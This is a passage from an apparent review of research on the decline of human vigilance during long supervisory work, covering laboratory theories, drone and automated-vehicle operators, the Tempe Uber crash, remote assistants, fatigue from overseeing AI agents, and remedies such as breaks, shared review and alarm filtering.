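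Experiments that change the task are more convincing. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026) describes an 18-minute experiment in which measured sensitivity fell much less in people who received feedback on their performance (an effect size of 0.40, versus 1.09 without it). If the watch had used up a fixed reserve, feedback should not have restored it. However, the researchers calculated sensitivity (d′) from hits and false alarms, so feedback may have prevented lapses instead of preserving sensitivity.

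The wartime radar operators are a counterexample to the theory, because their attention declined even though they had strong reasons to keep watching. A supporter can answer that after an hour without a blip, any single glance at the screen seems worthless, however much the mission matters. That may be right, but the same answer could explain almost any result. To test the theory, researchers would have to measure how much people value the watch and its alternatives before measuring their performance.

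### Is watching stressful?

*Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) argues that watching a quiet display is demanding and stressful, even if the observer looks relaxed. Observers in vigilance experiments rate their workload as high, and higher still when researchers make the signals harder to process. Questionnaires such as the Dundee scales show that people also become less engaged and more distressed, especially in harder tasks.

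The third kind of evidence comes from ultrasound measurements of how fast blood flows through the arteries that supply the brain. This flow tends to slow as detection declines. Warm and colleagues took this as independent evidence that people's mental resources were changing, because the measurement doesn't rely on people describing their own feelings.

The blood-flow evidence supports a link between the watch and brain activity, but it cannot distinguish depletion from disengagement. A slowing flow could mean that the brain has less capacity available, or that the observer is using less of it on the task, for example because they have decided to think about a holiday.

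The ratings are good evidence that the experiments were unpleasant, but the way they were run might be the cause. Peter Hancock, who helped to develop the plateau model of stress, later argued that the vigilance decrement results from the way researchers impose the watch. Volunteers have to look at something dull for someone else's purposes, at a pace they didn't choose, and they can't leave without spoiling the session. Any of this could cause distress, even if watching a display did not. In support of this view, Hemmerich and colleagues mention the finding that people perform better when they control the pace.

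Imposition can't easily explain why volunteers report more distress in a harder version of a task than in an easy one, since both groups are equally unable to leave. Hemmerich and colleagues also point to declines in attention in automated driving and military surveillance. Hancock could reasonably reply that employers impose watches too. A night-shift operator is no freer to leave than a volunteer, and usually has to stay longer.

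An experiment could test whether distress comes from being forced to sit there or from the work of watching. Half of the volunteers would choose when to start, how fast events arrive and when to stop. Each of the others would get a schedule chosen by someone in the first half, so both groups would see the same display for the same time. Some people in each group would only look at the display, with nothing to detect. If being forced to sit there causes the distress, having a choice should reduce it even among people who only look. If the work of watching causes it, people who have to detect signals should be more distressed than those who only look, whether or not they had a choice.

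### Where the dispute stands

Researchers now mostly accept that no single theory explains the decrement. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, conclude that it arises from a mixture of attentional control, motivation, mind-wandering, the surroundings and limits of the brain. They think recent evidence on motivation counts against simple depletion. Smilek helped to develop the control theory and Lupiáñez has published evidence against a loss of sensitivity, so they are not neutral, but the 2026 experiment by McCarley and colleagues also supports their view.

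Klein and Feltmate accept that lapses and very low false-alarm rates have made sensitivity appear to decline when it had not, but they think it would be wrong to rule out real declines in every task. They want researchers to sort tasks by type again, as Parasuraman and See did, using methods that avoid these errors. That seems fair, since nobody has yet tried the newer methods on most of the tasks in the older literature.

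Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that common vigilance tasks produce too few false alarms for reliable estimates of sensitivity and caution. Researchers can get more false alarms by making signals frequent and hard to distinguish from other events. Gyles and colleagues, for example, made one event in five a signal. Jerison had objected to this approach in the 1970s because few false alarms are part of what defines a watch, and changing that might remove what researchers want to explain.

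The problem is much worse outside the laboratory. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the hit rate from 85% to 70%, a researcher would need about 120 signals from early in the watch and another 120 from late in it. A night operator who gets one real alarm per shift would need about eight months of nightly work to supply them, and the data would show only that detection had fallen, not why.

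## Long supervisory sessions in real work

An operator whose console raises one real alarm a night produces too little data to show a decline in attention, so researchers have mostly studied volunteers watching artificial displays. *In Search of Vigilance* (Hancock, 2013) asks whether this method helps to create the decline that researchers observe. Hancock calls such effects iatrogenic, the medical term for illness caused by treatment.

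Laboratory watches are imposed on volunteers, mean nothing to them and have no consequences. Hancock prefers the term "invigilant increment" to "vigilance decrement" because he thinks people forced to monitor something gradually stop doing it, not necessarily that they lose the capacity. Wohleber and colleagues (2019) point out in *Vigilance and Automation* that real workplaces may lack the features of laboratory displays that Hancock blames for this.

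They contrast this with the view of Joel Warm, Hancock's former co-author. Warm thought a better display would not remove the problem, because automation turns operators from controllers into monitors.

Studying real work can test only some parts of Hancock's objection. A power controller's signals mean something, and missing one can black out a town, but the employer still imposes the watch. If attention also declines in such jobs, meaningless signals and a lack of consequences can't fully explain the decline, though the imposed watch still could. Most studies closer to the job are simulations, which copy its tasks but not its consequences.

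### Four hours with unmanned vehicles

In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) had people supervise several simulated vehicles for four hours. Software scheduled the vehicles' work, sometimes imperfectly, and needed the operator's input every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the condition. Even the busiest operators therefore had long stretches with nothing they had to do.

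Participants found it harder to keep their attention on the task as the session went on, and they were distracted for almost half of the session. Yet they generally became faster at reacting to events generated by the system. Practice may explain this, since four hours is long enough to get better at a new task. Reacting to these events is also easier than noticing a problem without an alert, which is the ability that a long watch is supposed to weaken.

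The best performer spent most of the time attending to the task, either fully or while doing something else. But the second-best did almost as well despite being distracted for nearly a third of the session. This person switched regularly between the vehicles and other things, and paid enough attention to help the software when needed.

A simple calculation shows when such a strategy can work. Suppose an operator watches for *A* seconds, looks away for *B* seconds and keeps repeating this. A problem starts at a random moment, and noticing it is useful only within the next *T* seconds. If *B* is longer than *T*, the chance of missing the problem is

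(*B* − *T*) / (*A* + *B*)

If *B* is shorter than *T*, the operator always looks back in time. Each operator in this table is away for a third of the time:

| Pattern of attention | Chance of a miss if noticing helps for 3 seconds | Chance of a miss if noticing helps for 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Away 2 seconds, watching 4 seconds | 0% | 0% |
| Away 6 seconds, watching 12 seconds | 17% | 0% |
| Away 5 minutes, watching 10 minutes | 33% | 0% |

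The formula overestimates the operator, because it assumes that anyone looking at the screen notices the problem and understands it at once. Still, it shows why total time spent distracted is a poor measure of danger. Reading a few pages of a book is safe for someone supervising slow vehicles that can wait ten minutes for help, but not for someone supervising a car.

The experiment doesn't settle Hancock's objection, because the vehicles weren't real, nobody could come to harm, and the session was imposed on participants, as in any laboratory watch. It does show that people can lose attention during a task with realistic decisions, just as they do when watching a blank clock face. Christin Hart's thesis, *Assessing the impact of low workload in supervisory control*, which Cummings supervised, examined a similar search-and-track mission and the physical, social and mental ways operators coped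 with having so little to do. Their need to cope suggests that filling the time is a substantial part of the job.

### Drone crews

Military drone crews, who do similar work for a living, report significant boredom, according to Cummings and colleagues. Wohleber and colleagues write that missions are often so monotonous that crews become tired, bored and easy to distract. An earlier drone study by Gunn, Warm and others also found a vigilance decrement.

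These reports suggest that boredom also occurs outside the laboratory, even when a crew's mission has a purpose and mistakes can kill people. They are weaker evidence that crews miss more targets as a shift goes on. Many crews work shifts around the clock, and a survey of only how exhausted they feel can't separate the effects of lost sleep from those of monotony. To find out whether detection declined, researchers would need to know which targets the crews missed and compare the start and end of shifts that began at different times of day.

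### Cars, aircraft and power networks

In 2018, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton had people monitor the road from a simulated automated car and report vehicles that had stopped dangerously at junctions. Participants detected fewer of these hazards as the drive went on and took longer to respond. They also found the task demanding and stressful. This is close to a classic vigilance result, but with a display meaningful to any driver. The drive was still simulated, so Hancock could fairly say that missing a hazard had no real consequences.

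Some supervisors have too much to do. Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, studied attention under multitasking in two experiments with 123 people. Participants followed a moving target in a driving simulator while responding to some signals and ignoring others. The researchers varied how quickly the signals came, which let them compare theories of why attention declines over time. The resource theory predicts a decline mainly when signals come quickly, and the arousal theory mainly when they come slowly. The opportunity-cost theory predicts that one task might improve while the other gets worse.

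Performance declined, but the decline began at different times on different measures, especially when signals came quickly. Rann and Almor conclude that no single explanation is enough. A supervisor might therefore keep doing one part of the job well while getting worse at another, and a manager who checked only the first part would miss the decline.

The combined task lasted only about 12 minutes, so the study is better evidence about busy work than about long work. Participants had also just done the signal task by itself, which gave them practice but may have tired them, so the starting point of the decline isn't clear. Constantly following a target is partly like driving, whereas a supervisor of an automated car may have nothing to do with their hands for an hour.

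*Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* (Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues, 2020) describes a longer test with air traffic controllers. It reports results for ten of the 14 Italian professionals recruited. The controllers managed simulated traffic, based on real flights at Munich airport, in two 45-minute scenarios. The level of automation adapted in one scenario, while in the other the software did nearly everything and the controllers mainly supervised it.

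The researchers had first recorded electrical activity in the brains of 13 students during a reaction-time test, to find patterns that went with falling vigilance. Similar patterns appeared in the controllers, and a computer program could classify changes in their vigilance with up to 84% accuracy. This suggests that the laboratory and the simulated control room have something in common, but it doesn't show that a less vigilant controller would have missed a conflict between two aircraft. The program would also be a nuisance in a real control room. If it classified a controller's vigilance every minute with 84% accuracy, it would be wrong about seven times in a 45-minute session.

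Only one of these studies measured people doing their actual jobs. For *Control Room Operators' Cue Utilization Predicts Cognitive Resource Consumption*, Sturman, Wiggins and colleagues (2019) studied 38 network controllers, with an average of 8.8 years in the role, in four Australian electricity control rooms. The researchers wanted to know whether controllers who made better use of cues needed less mental effort to monitor the network. A cue is a feature that experience has linked to an event. For example, a controller may learn that a certain pattern of failed circuit breakers usually means a particular fault, and so know where to look.

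Each controller first took an online test with five kinds of task, such as finding the main problem in a diagram of a substation or judging how closely two terms were related. The researchers used the results to divide the controllers into higher and lower users of cues. Then, during two 20-minute periods of an ordinary working day, the controllers wore glasses that tracked their eyes and a sensor above the right eyebrow that measured oxygen in the blood at the front of the brain. The researchers compared the readings with those from a short rest beforehand, and adjusted statistically for how busy each controller felt.

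In both periods, oxygen levels rose less in the controllers who used cues better. Sturman and colleagues take this to mean that monitoring took them less mental effort. The groups didn't differ significantly in how often their eyes stopped, how far their eyes moved or how widely they searched, although the researchers had expected the better cue users to search more narrowly.

This is a good reason to think that knowing a system makes it easier to watch, and it fits Fisk and Schneider's earlier finding that practised observers can avoid a decline. But the study measured effort over 20 minutes and did not record whether anyone missed a fault. A controller's oxygen could have risen less because they monitored efficiently or because they monitored less. The researchers also didn't assign anyone to learn cues, so the better cue users may have differed in other ways that made the work easier.

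Together, these studies make it hard to attribute the decline solely to meaningless displays. But none of them included a count of missed faults over a whole shift of real work, so an employer can't use them to estimate how much a trained operator's detection will fall by the third hour.

### The crash in Tempe

A fatal crash on 18 March 2018 left a much more detailed record of one supervisor's attention. A test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at night, with one operator in the driver's seat, when it struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), combines the car's data with video from a camera that faced the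 operator.

The car had been on public roads for almost 39 minutes and moving for 31.5 of them. The operator spent 34% of the moving time, or nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. According to a streaming service's records, her account was playing a television programme throughout the drive. She looked down 23 times in about the last three minutes. Seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds.

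| Time before impact | What the car's software did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | Drove at about 44 mph | Looked down |
| 5.6 seconds | Detected the pedestrian but took her for a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Recognised an emergency and held off braking for one second | Looked up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 seconds | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
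| 0.02 seconds | Handed over control | Began steering left |

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The operator's short glances away mostly left enough time for that, but the last one, at about five seconds, was too long.

Uber's engineers designed the software on the assumption that someone would be watching. Because they worried about false alarms, it delayed hard braking for one second in an emergency, and it gave no alert when that second began. The operator could respond to an alert, since earlier in the drive she had taken control three seconds after the system warned her that it was about to switch itself off. But the software identified the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, so even an immediate alert would have been too late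 for a three-second response.

#### Was it a vigilance decrement?

The timing of the crash doesn't fit well with an operator who watched carefully at first and then lost attention during a monotonous drive. The programme was already playing before the car reached a public road. The operator's longest look down, 26.5 seconds, came about 15 minutes into the drive, on the same stretch of road where the crash happened on the next lap. The NTSB also ruled out fatigue. The company required a break after at most 4.5 hours of driving, but even a much stricter rule would probably not have prevented a crash in the first hour.

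The NTSB described the operator's prolonged distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency". "Complacency" clearly fits as a description, since the car was a prototype and operators said they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, but it is less useful as an explanation. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, which may have taught her to trust it too much. She may equally have been bored with the route, or used to having a programme on, without any particular opinion about the software. The record of where she looked doesn't establish what she expected the car to do.

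The case also bears on Hancock's objection, because the operator looked away from the road even though the watch had a purpose and deadly consequences. The watch was still imposed and repetitive, so the case doesn't refute the part of his argument about being forced to monitor.

#### The company's part

When the operator began her training, Uber put two people in each test car. One monitored the road from the driver's seat, and the other noted unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, the company gave both jobs to one person. It had installed a tablet that made notes quicker to enter, and using one operator per car let it run more cars.

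The NTSB accepted that the tablet made the work simpler but concluded that the change still increased the demands on the remaining operator, who now had to look away from the road to use it. The second person had also helped watch the road, and their presence had reminded the driver to pay attention. A driver would find it hard to stream a television programme for 39 minutes beside a colleague who was there to record problems.

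Uber could have discovered the problem earlier. It had cameras facing its operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones through such checks, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Because the checks were so rare, these 18 cases are weak evidence of how many operators were using phones. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's recordings before the crash.

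Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while Uber's software was driving, partly because the two radar systems might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming the sensors worked ideally. The car's automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

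The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The operator's distraction explains why the last safeguard failed that night, but Uber's part was not secondary, because its decisions had made so much depend on that safeguard every night. With 254 operators working from Tempe alone, Uber should have expected that some would look away.

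### Safety operators and remote assistants in 2026

Companies still put people in the driver's seat to test automated vehicles. In Singapore's Punggol district, residents have been taking free trial rides in autonomous shuttles. CNA's *Autonomous vehicle safety operators debunk misconceptions* (2026) reports that the shuttles' safety operators reject the idea that they "sit there and do nothing". Their duties include learning to drive from the left-hand seat and giving feedback on the vehicle's performance.

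Such duties may make the job less boring, but they can also take attention from the road, as the tablet did in Tempe. A list of duties therefore doesn't show whether an operator will be watching the road at the right moment.

On 5 November 2026, a shuttle run by Grab failed to give way to a woman and a child at a pedestrian crossing in Punggol, according to AsiaOne's *Grab reviewing incident after autonomous shuttle fails to give way* (2026). The Land Transport Authority told Grab to pause some of its testing. CNA's *LTA directs Grab to pause some AV testing after near miss* (2026) reports that the shuttle was trying out a new route. A near miss like this could happen because the operator was looking elsewhere, expected the shuttle to stop, or saw the danger too late to act. Investigators would need a gaze record like the one from Tempe to tell which of these happened.

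When the software in a driverless taxi is uncertain, it can send a question to a remote assistant, a person elsewhere who gives the car information or advice without driving it. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what followed. The car sent a question to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, but nobody was hurt.

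In this case the software acted cautiously, and the assistant overrode it. The system had also directed the assistant to the exact question that mattered, so the error was different from missing a blip on a quiet radar screen. The assistant may have had an unclear picture, answered too quickly, or been influenced by other drivers, four of whom passed the bus before the answer came. Long hours might have contributed, but the preliminary account contains no evidence of that, and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. It would help to know how long the assistant had been working, how many questions had come in that hour and how long the answer took.

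Like Bainbridge's plant operator, a remote assistant must suddenly judge a situation without having followed it. Someone sitting in the car would have seen the bus slow down, the lights come on and the children waiting. An assistant who stayed alert all morning would still lack that context, so keeping vigilance from declining might not have prevented this mistake.

The incident was one of many involving Waymo cars and school buses. Austin's school district counted at least 19 violations, according to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet. In December 2025, before the incident with the assistant, Waymo had announced a recall to update the software in 3,067 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that federal regulators opened a further inquiry in November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles. A Senate investigation has also raised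 concerns about how companies use remote assistants. But most of this evidence is about the cars, and one wrong answer can't establish how often assistants make mistakes.

Counting only errors would also misrepresent the job. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, an assistant in Novi called the emergency number and later directed the car to the kerb. To estimate an error rate, investigators would need a random sample of all requests, including those that the assistant answered correctly and nobody had reason to review.

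### Overseeing several AI tools

Office workers who supervise AI agents usually complain instead that the work never lets up. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, March 2026) reports a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers by researchers from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside. The paper defines "brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. Among people who used AI at work, 14% said they had experienced it. Work that required a lot of oversight was associated with 12% more mental fatigue.

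Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) adds that people who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk. They described a buzzing feeling, mental fog, headaches and slower decisions. A finance director who had gone back and forth with an AI tool for a long time "couldn't even comprehend if what I had created even made sense". This symptom is serious for supervisors because their job is to judge whether the output makes sense.

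The survey asked whether people had ever had this kind of fatigue, so the 14% doesn't measure how many have it now or have it often. The question also named AI as the cause, so to answer yes, people had to decide that AI had tired them. That might be hard to judge for someone who had spent the same day in meetings. Sampling error is a smaller problem. If most of those surveyed used AI, it would move the figure by only about two percentage points either way.

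The 12% also needs careful interpretation because, if it compares average ratings, its size depends partly on how the researchers numbered the scale. For example, a rise from 2.5 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 5 is 12%. If the same five answers were numbered from 0 to 4, that rise would be from 1.5 to 1.8, or 20%.

More importantly, the survey can't show that oversight caused the fatigue. It questioned people at one point in time, so it has no record of how tired they were before they began to supervise agents. People with hectic jobs may be more likely both to use several agents and to be tired. Suppose that workers in hectic jobs rate their fatigue at 3.0 on average and those in calmer jobs at 2.4, and that overseeing AI has no effect at all. If 75% of heavy overseers have hectic jobs, against 25% of everyone else, the averages come to:

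- heavy overseers: 0.75 × 3.0 + 0.25 × 2.4 = 2.85
- everyone else: 0.25 × 3.0 + 0.75 × 2.4 = 2.55

The people who did a lot of overseeing would be about 12% more tired, even though overseeing the agents hadn't caused the difference. Researchers can adjust only for the job differences they have measured.

Fatigue could also affect the answers about oversight. Tired people may find it harder to check an agent's work and so give oversight a higher rating. Because the same people rated both fatigue and oversight in the same survey, a bad week could raise both ratings. But people who found the agents exhausting may have stopped using them or left their jobs, in which case the survey would understate the problem.

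BCG is a consultancy that advises companies on using AI, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. That is a good reason to want the full questionnaire, the data, and a replication by someone with less of a commercial interest. BCG's interest isn't evidence of a mistake, and it is not obvious which answer would suit the firm better.

A company about to introduce agents could test the claim fairly cheaply by randomly choosing which teams get them first and having everyone rate their fatigue a few times a day for several weeks before and after. If the early teams became more tired than those still waiting, the likely cause would be the agents or the way the company introduced them. The company could also vary how many agents each person oversaw, while keeping total work the same, to find out whether oversight itself was the problem. Until someone does this, the survey is best read as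 a sign that many people find such work exhausting.

### What a missed fault can mean

A late response to a stopped robot looks much the same in an incident report whether the operator had been watching for too long, was using a phone, had nothing to do or had too much to do. The remedies differ, and the wrong one can make things worse. Other records can help to distinguish the causes:

| Cause | What the records would show | What would help | What would probably not help |
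|---|---|---|---|
| Decline with time | Good detection early in the shift and worse detection later, at the same workload | Relief before the decline begins | A ban on phones |
| Distraction | Long looks away from the display, perhaps from the first minute | Removing the distraction and checking that people are watching | A break after two hours |
| Boredom | Few events, falling interest and a search for other things to do | A more varied job | Taking away more tasks |
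| Overload | Requests piling up, with the operator busy throughout | Fewer machines or less to check | Extra alerts |

These causes often occur together. Boredom leads people to pick up their phones, and on many night shifts the last hours are the quietest, so boredom increases as the shift goes on. People in the same job may need different help. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues (2012) had participants supervise unmanned vehicles for two four-hour sessions, one with alerts to regain their attention and one without. The results suggested that alerts can help people who are distracted much of the time but may not suit those who can stay attentive without them.

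An employer could separate the effect of time on shift from other causes of missed faults by planting harmless test faults at random moments. Twenty operators who each met six test faults early in their shifts and six late would supply 120 of each, about the number needed to detect a fall from 85% to 70% in the share of faults noticed. The test might need somewhat more, since faults met by the same person are not fully independent. Comparing quiet and busy hours at the same point in the shift would show how much boredom or overload added to the misses. The employer would have to keep the test faults rare, because a shift is no longer quiet if the operator expects one every half-hour.

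## How operators and organisations cope

Coping is whatever a person thinks or does to manage demands they judge stressful, whether or not it works. In 1998 Gerald Matthews, who led the work on the Dundee questionnaire, and Sian Campbell divided coping with a demanding task into task-focused coping, emotion-focused coping and avoidance.

An operator with three stalled robots who works out which one to free first is using task-focused coping. In emotion-focused coping, people deal with their feelings about the problem. The operator might breathe slowly to calm down, or dwell on having sent a robot into a ditch. Avoidance means withdrawing effort or attention from the task, as when an operator stops opening object reports and hopes they are all false.

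### Which forms go with better performance

In this research, task-focused coping tends to go with staying engaged, emotion-focused coping with distress and worry, and avoidance with giving up on the task. Personality explains part of this pattern. In *Emotional intelligence, personality, and task-induced stress*, Matthews, Emo and colleagues randomly assigned 200 people to one of four tasks, three of them designed to be stressful. People prone to negative emotions were more distressed and worried, and relied more on emotion-focused coping. Conscientious people relied more on task-focused coping.

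How people cope also depends on the situation. In *Sustained performance under overload*, Matthews and Campbell (2009) gave people a fast task meant to overload their attention, and put some of them under more time pressure than others. Those under more pressure tended to make less effort, become less engaged and avoid the task more. This suggests that some operators on timed missions will ease off as time runs out. But people differed a great deal in how they judged the task and coped with it, and these differences helped to predict how well they performed.

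One explanation is that coping takes attention. A person who is trying to calm down or thinking about something else has less attention left for the display. In *Individual differences in performance, workload, and stress in sustained attention*, Szalma (2009) tested a version of this idea with 96 students who watched a display for 24 minutes. Pessimistic students used more emotion-focused coping, as expected, but they detected signals as well as the others and their performance did not decline faster. Either their coping took little attention or they made up for it by trying harder, which would fit Hockey's theory.

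Distress seems to matter when the work is hard. Wohleber and colleagues had 131 students supervise four simulated drones for two hours, and the more distressed students performed worse in the more demanding conditions. The students rated their distress after the session, so doing badly may have caused the distress. Most studies of coping have the same problem, so they can't show that an operator would do better by switching from one way of coping to another.

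Some forms of emotion-focused coping, such as slow breathing, are likely to help, while others, such as self-blame, are not. *Psychological, physical, and cognitive factors that influence tactical performance*, which studied military tasks in virtual reality, found that coping skills were more closely associated with performance than the other kinds of factor it measured. It suggests that the best form of coping depends on the moment. For example, guided relaxation may be useful before a fitness test, and encouraging self-talk during it.

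### When doing nothing is coping

The three forms are hard to tell apart when an operator does nothing. When a tracked vehicle stops at a doorway, one operator might leave it alone because they think the software will probably get it through, and plan to look again in 20 seconds. Another might do the same because they can't face one more problem. The command logs would be identical, and a questionnaire that asked how detached they had stayed might give both the same score.

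The outcome doesn't settle it either, because the robot may free itself in both cases. Leaving the robot alone can also be the best decision, as it was in one of the tunnels Jiang and colleagues tested.

A better sign of task-focused coping is having a rule for when to stop waiting. One participant in the same experiment waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself in that time. A trainer could pause a simulated run, ask the operator what would make them step in, and then check an eye-movement record to see whether they looked back at the robot. An operator who names a condition but never checks for it is probably avoiding the task.

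Operators can also keep busy to avoid other work. One may drive a robot by joystick, for example, partly to escape a growing queue of reports. In the long, quiet missions that Christin Hart studied, people kept themselves much busier than the mission required. Busier operators did better at searching for targets and destroying hostile ones, but they made it harder for the automation to track targets. The top performers coped with boredom either by concentrating intensely or by timing when they switched their attention.

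### Breaks and rotation

Operators have difficulty noticing when their own attention is drifting, so organisations have good reason to change the work itself. Rest breaks are the oldest way to do this. In Norman Mackworth's wartime research, observers who alternated half an hour of monitoring a clock with half an hour of rest roughly maintained their initial performance.

Half-hour turns add the cost of a second person for every screen, unless the resting person can do other useful work. They also require 15 handovers in an eight-hour shift. If it takes ten minutes to understand what the system has been doing, the new operator spends a third of every turn catching up. Half-hour turns therefore suit a radar screen, where a newcomer needs little history, better than a chemical plant or a team of robots.

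A much shorter interruption might be enough to prevent the decline. In 2011 Atsunori Ariga and Alejandro Lleras reported that people who twice switched briefly to a second task during a long watch showed no decline, while those who never switched did. They argued that the mind gradually stops responding to an unchanging goal, much as people stop noticing a constant sound, and that a brief change of task renews the goal. If so, employers could prevent the decline at almost no cost.

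Helton and Russell challenged this idea in *Rest is best* (2015). In their first experiment, 266 students judged whether a small oval appeared near the centre of a screen or slightly farther away. After nearly two minutes, some rested, some switched to looking for a letter, and the rest carried on with the ovals. About 1 minute 46 seconds later, everyone did the original task again. Sensitivity in the table runs from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect).

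| During the interruption | Students | Change in sensitivity | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested, with a countdown | 90 | +0.016 | +18 ms |
| Looked for a letter | 84 | −0.024 | +33 ms |
| Carried on | 92 | −0.025 | +70 ms |

Switching to the letter task slowed people less than carrying on did, but their sensitivity fell by almost the same amount. Only rest improved sensitivity. In a second experiment with 521 students, which added two memory tasks, rest was again best and carrying on was worst.

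This is good evidence that not every change of task works as a break. It is weaker evidence against Ariga and Lleras's findings, because their interruptions were much shorter and did not involve a new watch. The sessions in the first experiment also lasted only about four and a half minutes, so they provide little evidence about an operator's second hour. An employer who rotates staff from one monitoring screen to another probably gives them much less relief than a real rest would.

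The students who rested knew exactly when they would have to start again. Helton and Russell suggest that some earlier breaks failed because people did not know when the break would end and spent it waiting for a signal. A coffee break may fail for the same reason if the operator has to listen for a call.

An organisation can also let operators act on what they detect. Wohleber and colleagues describe a drone simulation by Parsons, Warm and others in which people could use the mouse to destroy any threat they spotted, and detection did not decline over time. The action has to be part of the monitoring task, though, or it will distract operators as the tablet did in Tempe.

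### Sharing responsibility

A second person can make the work less stressful by taking over some of the tasks and by catching mistakes, so that less depends on any one decision. Data61's safety observers, for example, relieved some of the first operator's worry.

The relief can also make both people less careful, since each may assume that the other is checking. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 70% of faults. Two reviewers who each catch 70% independently would together catch 91%, because both would miss a fault only 9% of the time. But if each relaxes and catches only 45%, the pair catches 1 − 0.55², or about 70%. That is about the same as one reviewer working alone, though both may feel calmer.

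Two reviewers may also miss the same faults. If both read the same misleading summary of what an agent has done, the second reading adds little. An organisation can reduce this problem by having the second reviewer start from the raw records and reach a verdict before seeing the first one. It can reduce loafing by giving each person a different part to check, so that nobody else will catch a fault they miss, but this gives up some of the protection of a double check.

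A colleague's presence can also make an operator more attentive. Uber lost this benefit when it removed the second person from its test cars. An employer who adds a second person should measure how many problems the two catch together before assuming that they catch twice as many as one.

### Stimulants and other enhancement techniques

Some organisations might prefer to improve operators' attention directly rather than change their schedules. In *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques*, Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues (2019) reviewed methods ranging from caffeine, chewing gum and music to prescription drugs and electrical stimulation. They favour the newer methods but report many contradictory results.

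Some of the most relevant evidence concerns modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, because researchers have tested it on pilots. In one study, ten pilots stayed awake for 37 hours and rated themselves more alert and confident with the drug. Another tested six pilots in a helicopter simulator during 40-hour periods without sleep. These studies were small and relied heavily on the pilots' own ratings. The pilots had also lost a night's sleep, so the studies don't show that the drug would help a rested operator with a boring job. Al-Shargie and colleagues list headaches, insomnia and nausea among the possible side effects of such drugs.

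Caffeine is easier to justify because it is cheap and familiar, but it mainly treats sleepiness. An operator who drinks coffee late in a night shift may sleep badly afterwards and start the next shift worse off.

Transcranial direct current stimulation passes a weak current through the scalp to make brain cells more or less likely to fire. In one experiment, 30 minutes of it improved performance on Mackworth's clock at least as much as caffeine did. In another, people's minds wandered more but their accuracy did not change. In a third, performance was worse near the end of the task. The effect seems to vary with the person, the task and the position of the electrodes. Al-Shargie and colleagues doubt that it will ever be practical.

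Music sometimes improves detection, though researchers disagree about whether its rhythm or its familiarity is responsible. It may do more harm than good for an operator who also has to listen for alarms. People who regularly play action video games often do better on tests of attention, but they may differ from others in many ways, so the games may not be the cause. In Hart's long missions, people with more gaming experience did worse at destroying hostile targets.

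### Filtering false alarms

Designers can reduce the number of things that need an operator's attention. Of the 203 object reports that Data61's robots sent in the final, 174 were false. A filter that removed 80% of the false reports would have left the operator with 139 fewer to check, saving about 23 minutes of a 60-minute run at ten seconds per report. If it had also removed 5% of the real reports by mistake, one or two would have been lost. The time saved would justify losing a second picture of a backpack, but not the only picture of a survivor.

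Team CoSTAR, led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the same competition, instead made each report quicker to check. Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues explain in *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (2022) that a review used to take about 90 seconds, partly because the operator had to compare positions in a separate program and type in corrections. The new interface put the map and the pictures together, let the operator drag an object to the right place, and added keyboard shortcuts. These changes cut a review to about 15 seconds. The team then lowered the software's threshold, and the operator could check nearly six times as many reports in the same time.

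Neither approach makes unreliable software harmless. Wohleber and colleagues cite a review of 20 studies by Wickens and Dixon, which found that automation less than about 70% reliable was worse than no automation. Reliability in this sense differs from the share of alarms that are real. Suppose a detector examines 10,000 pictures, 20 of which show an object. If it finds 18 of those 20 and raises 100 false alarms, it is right about 99% of the pictures, but only 15% of its alarms are real.

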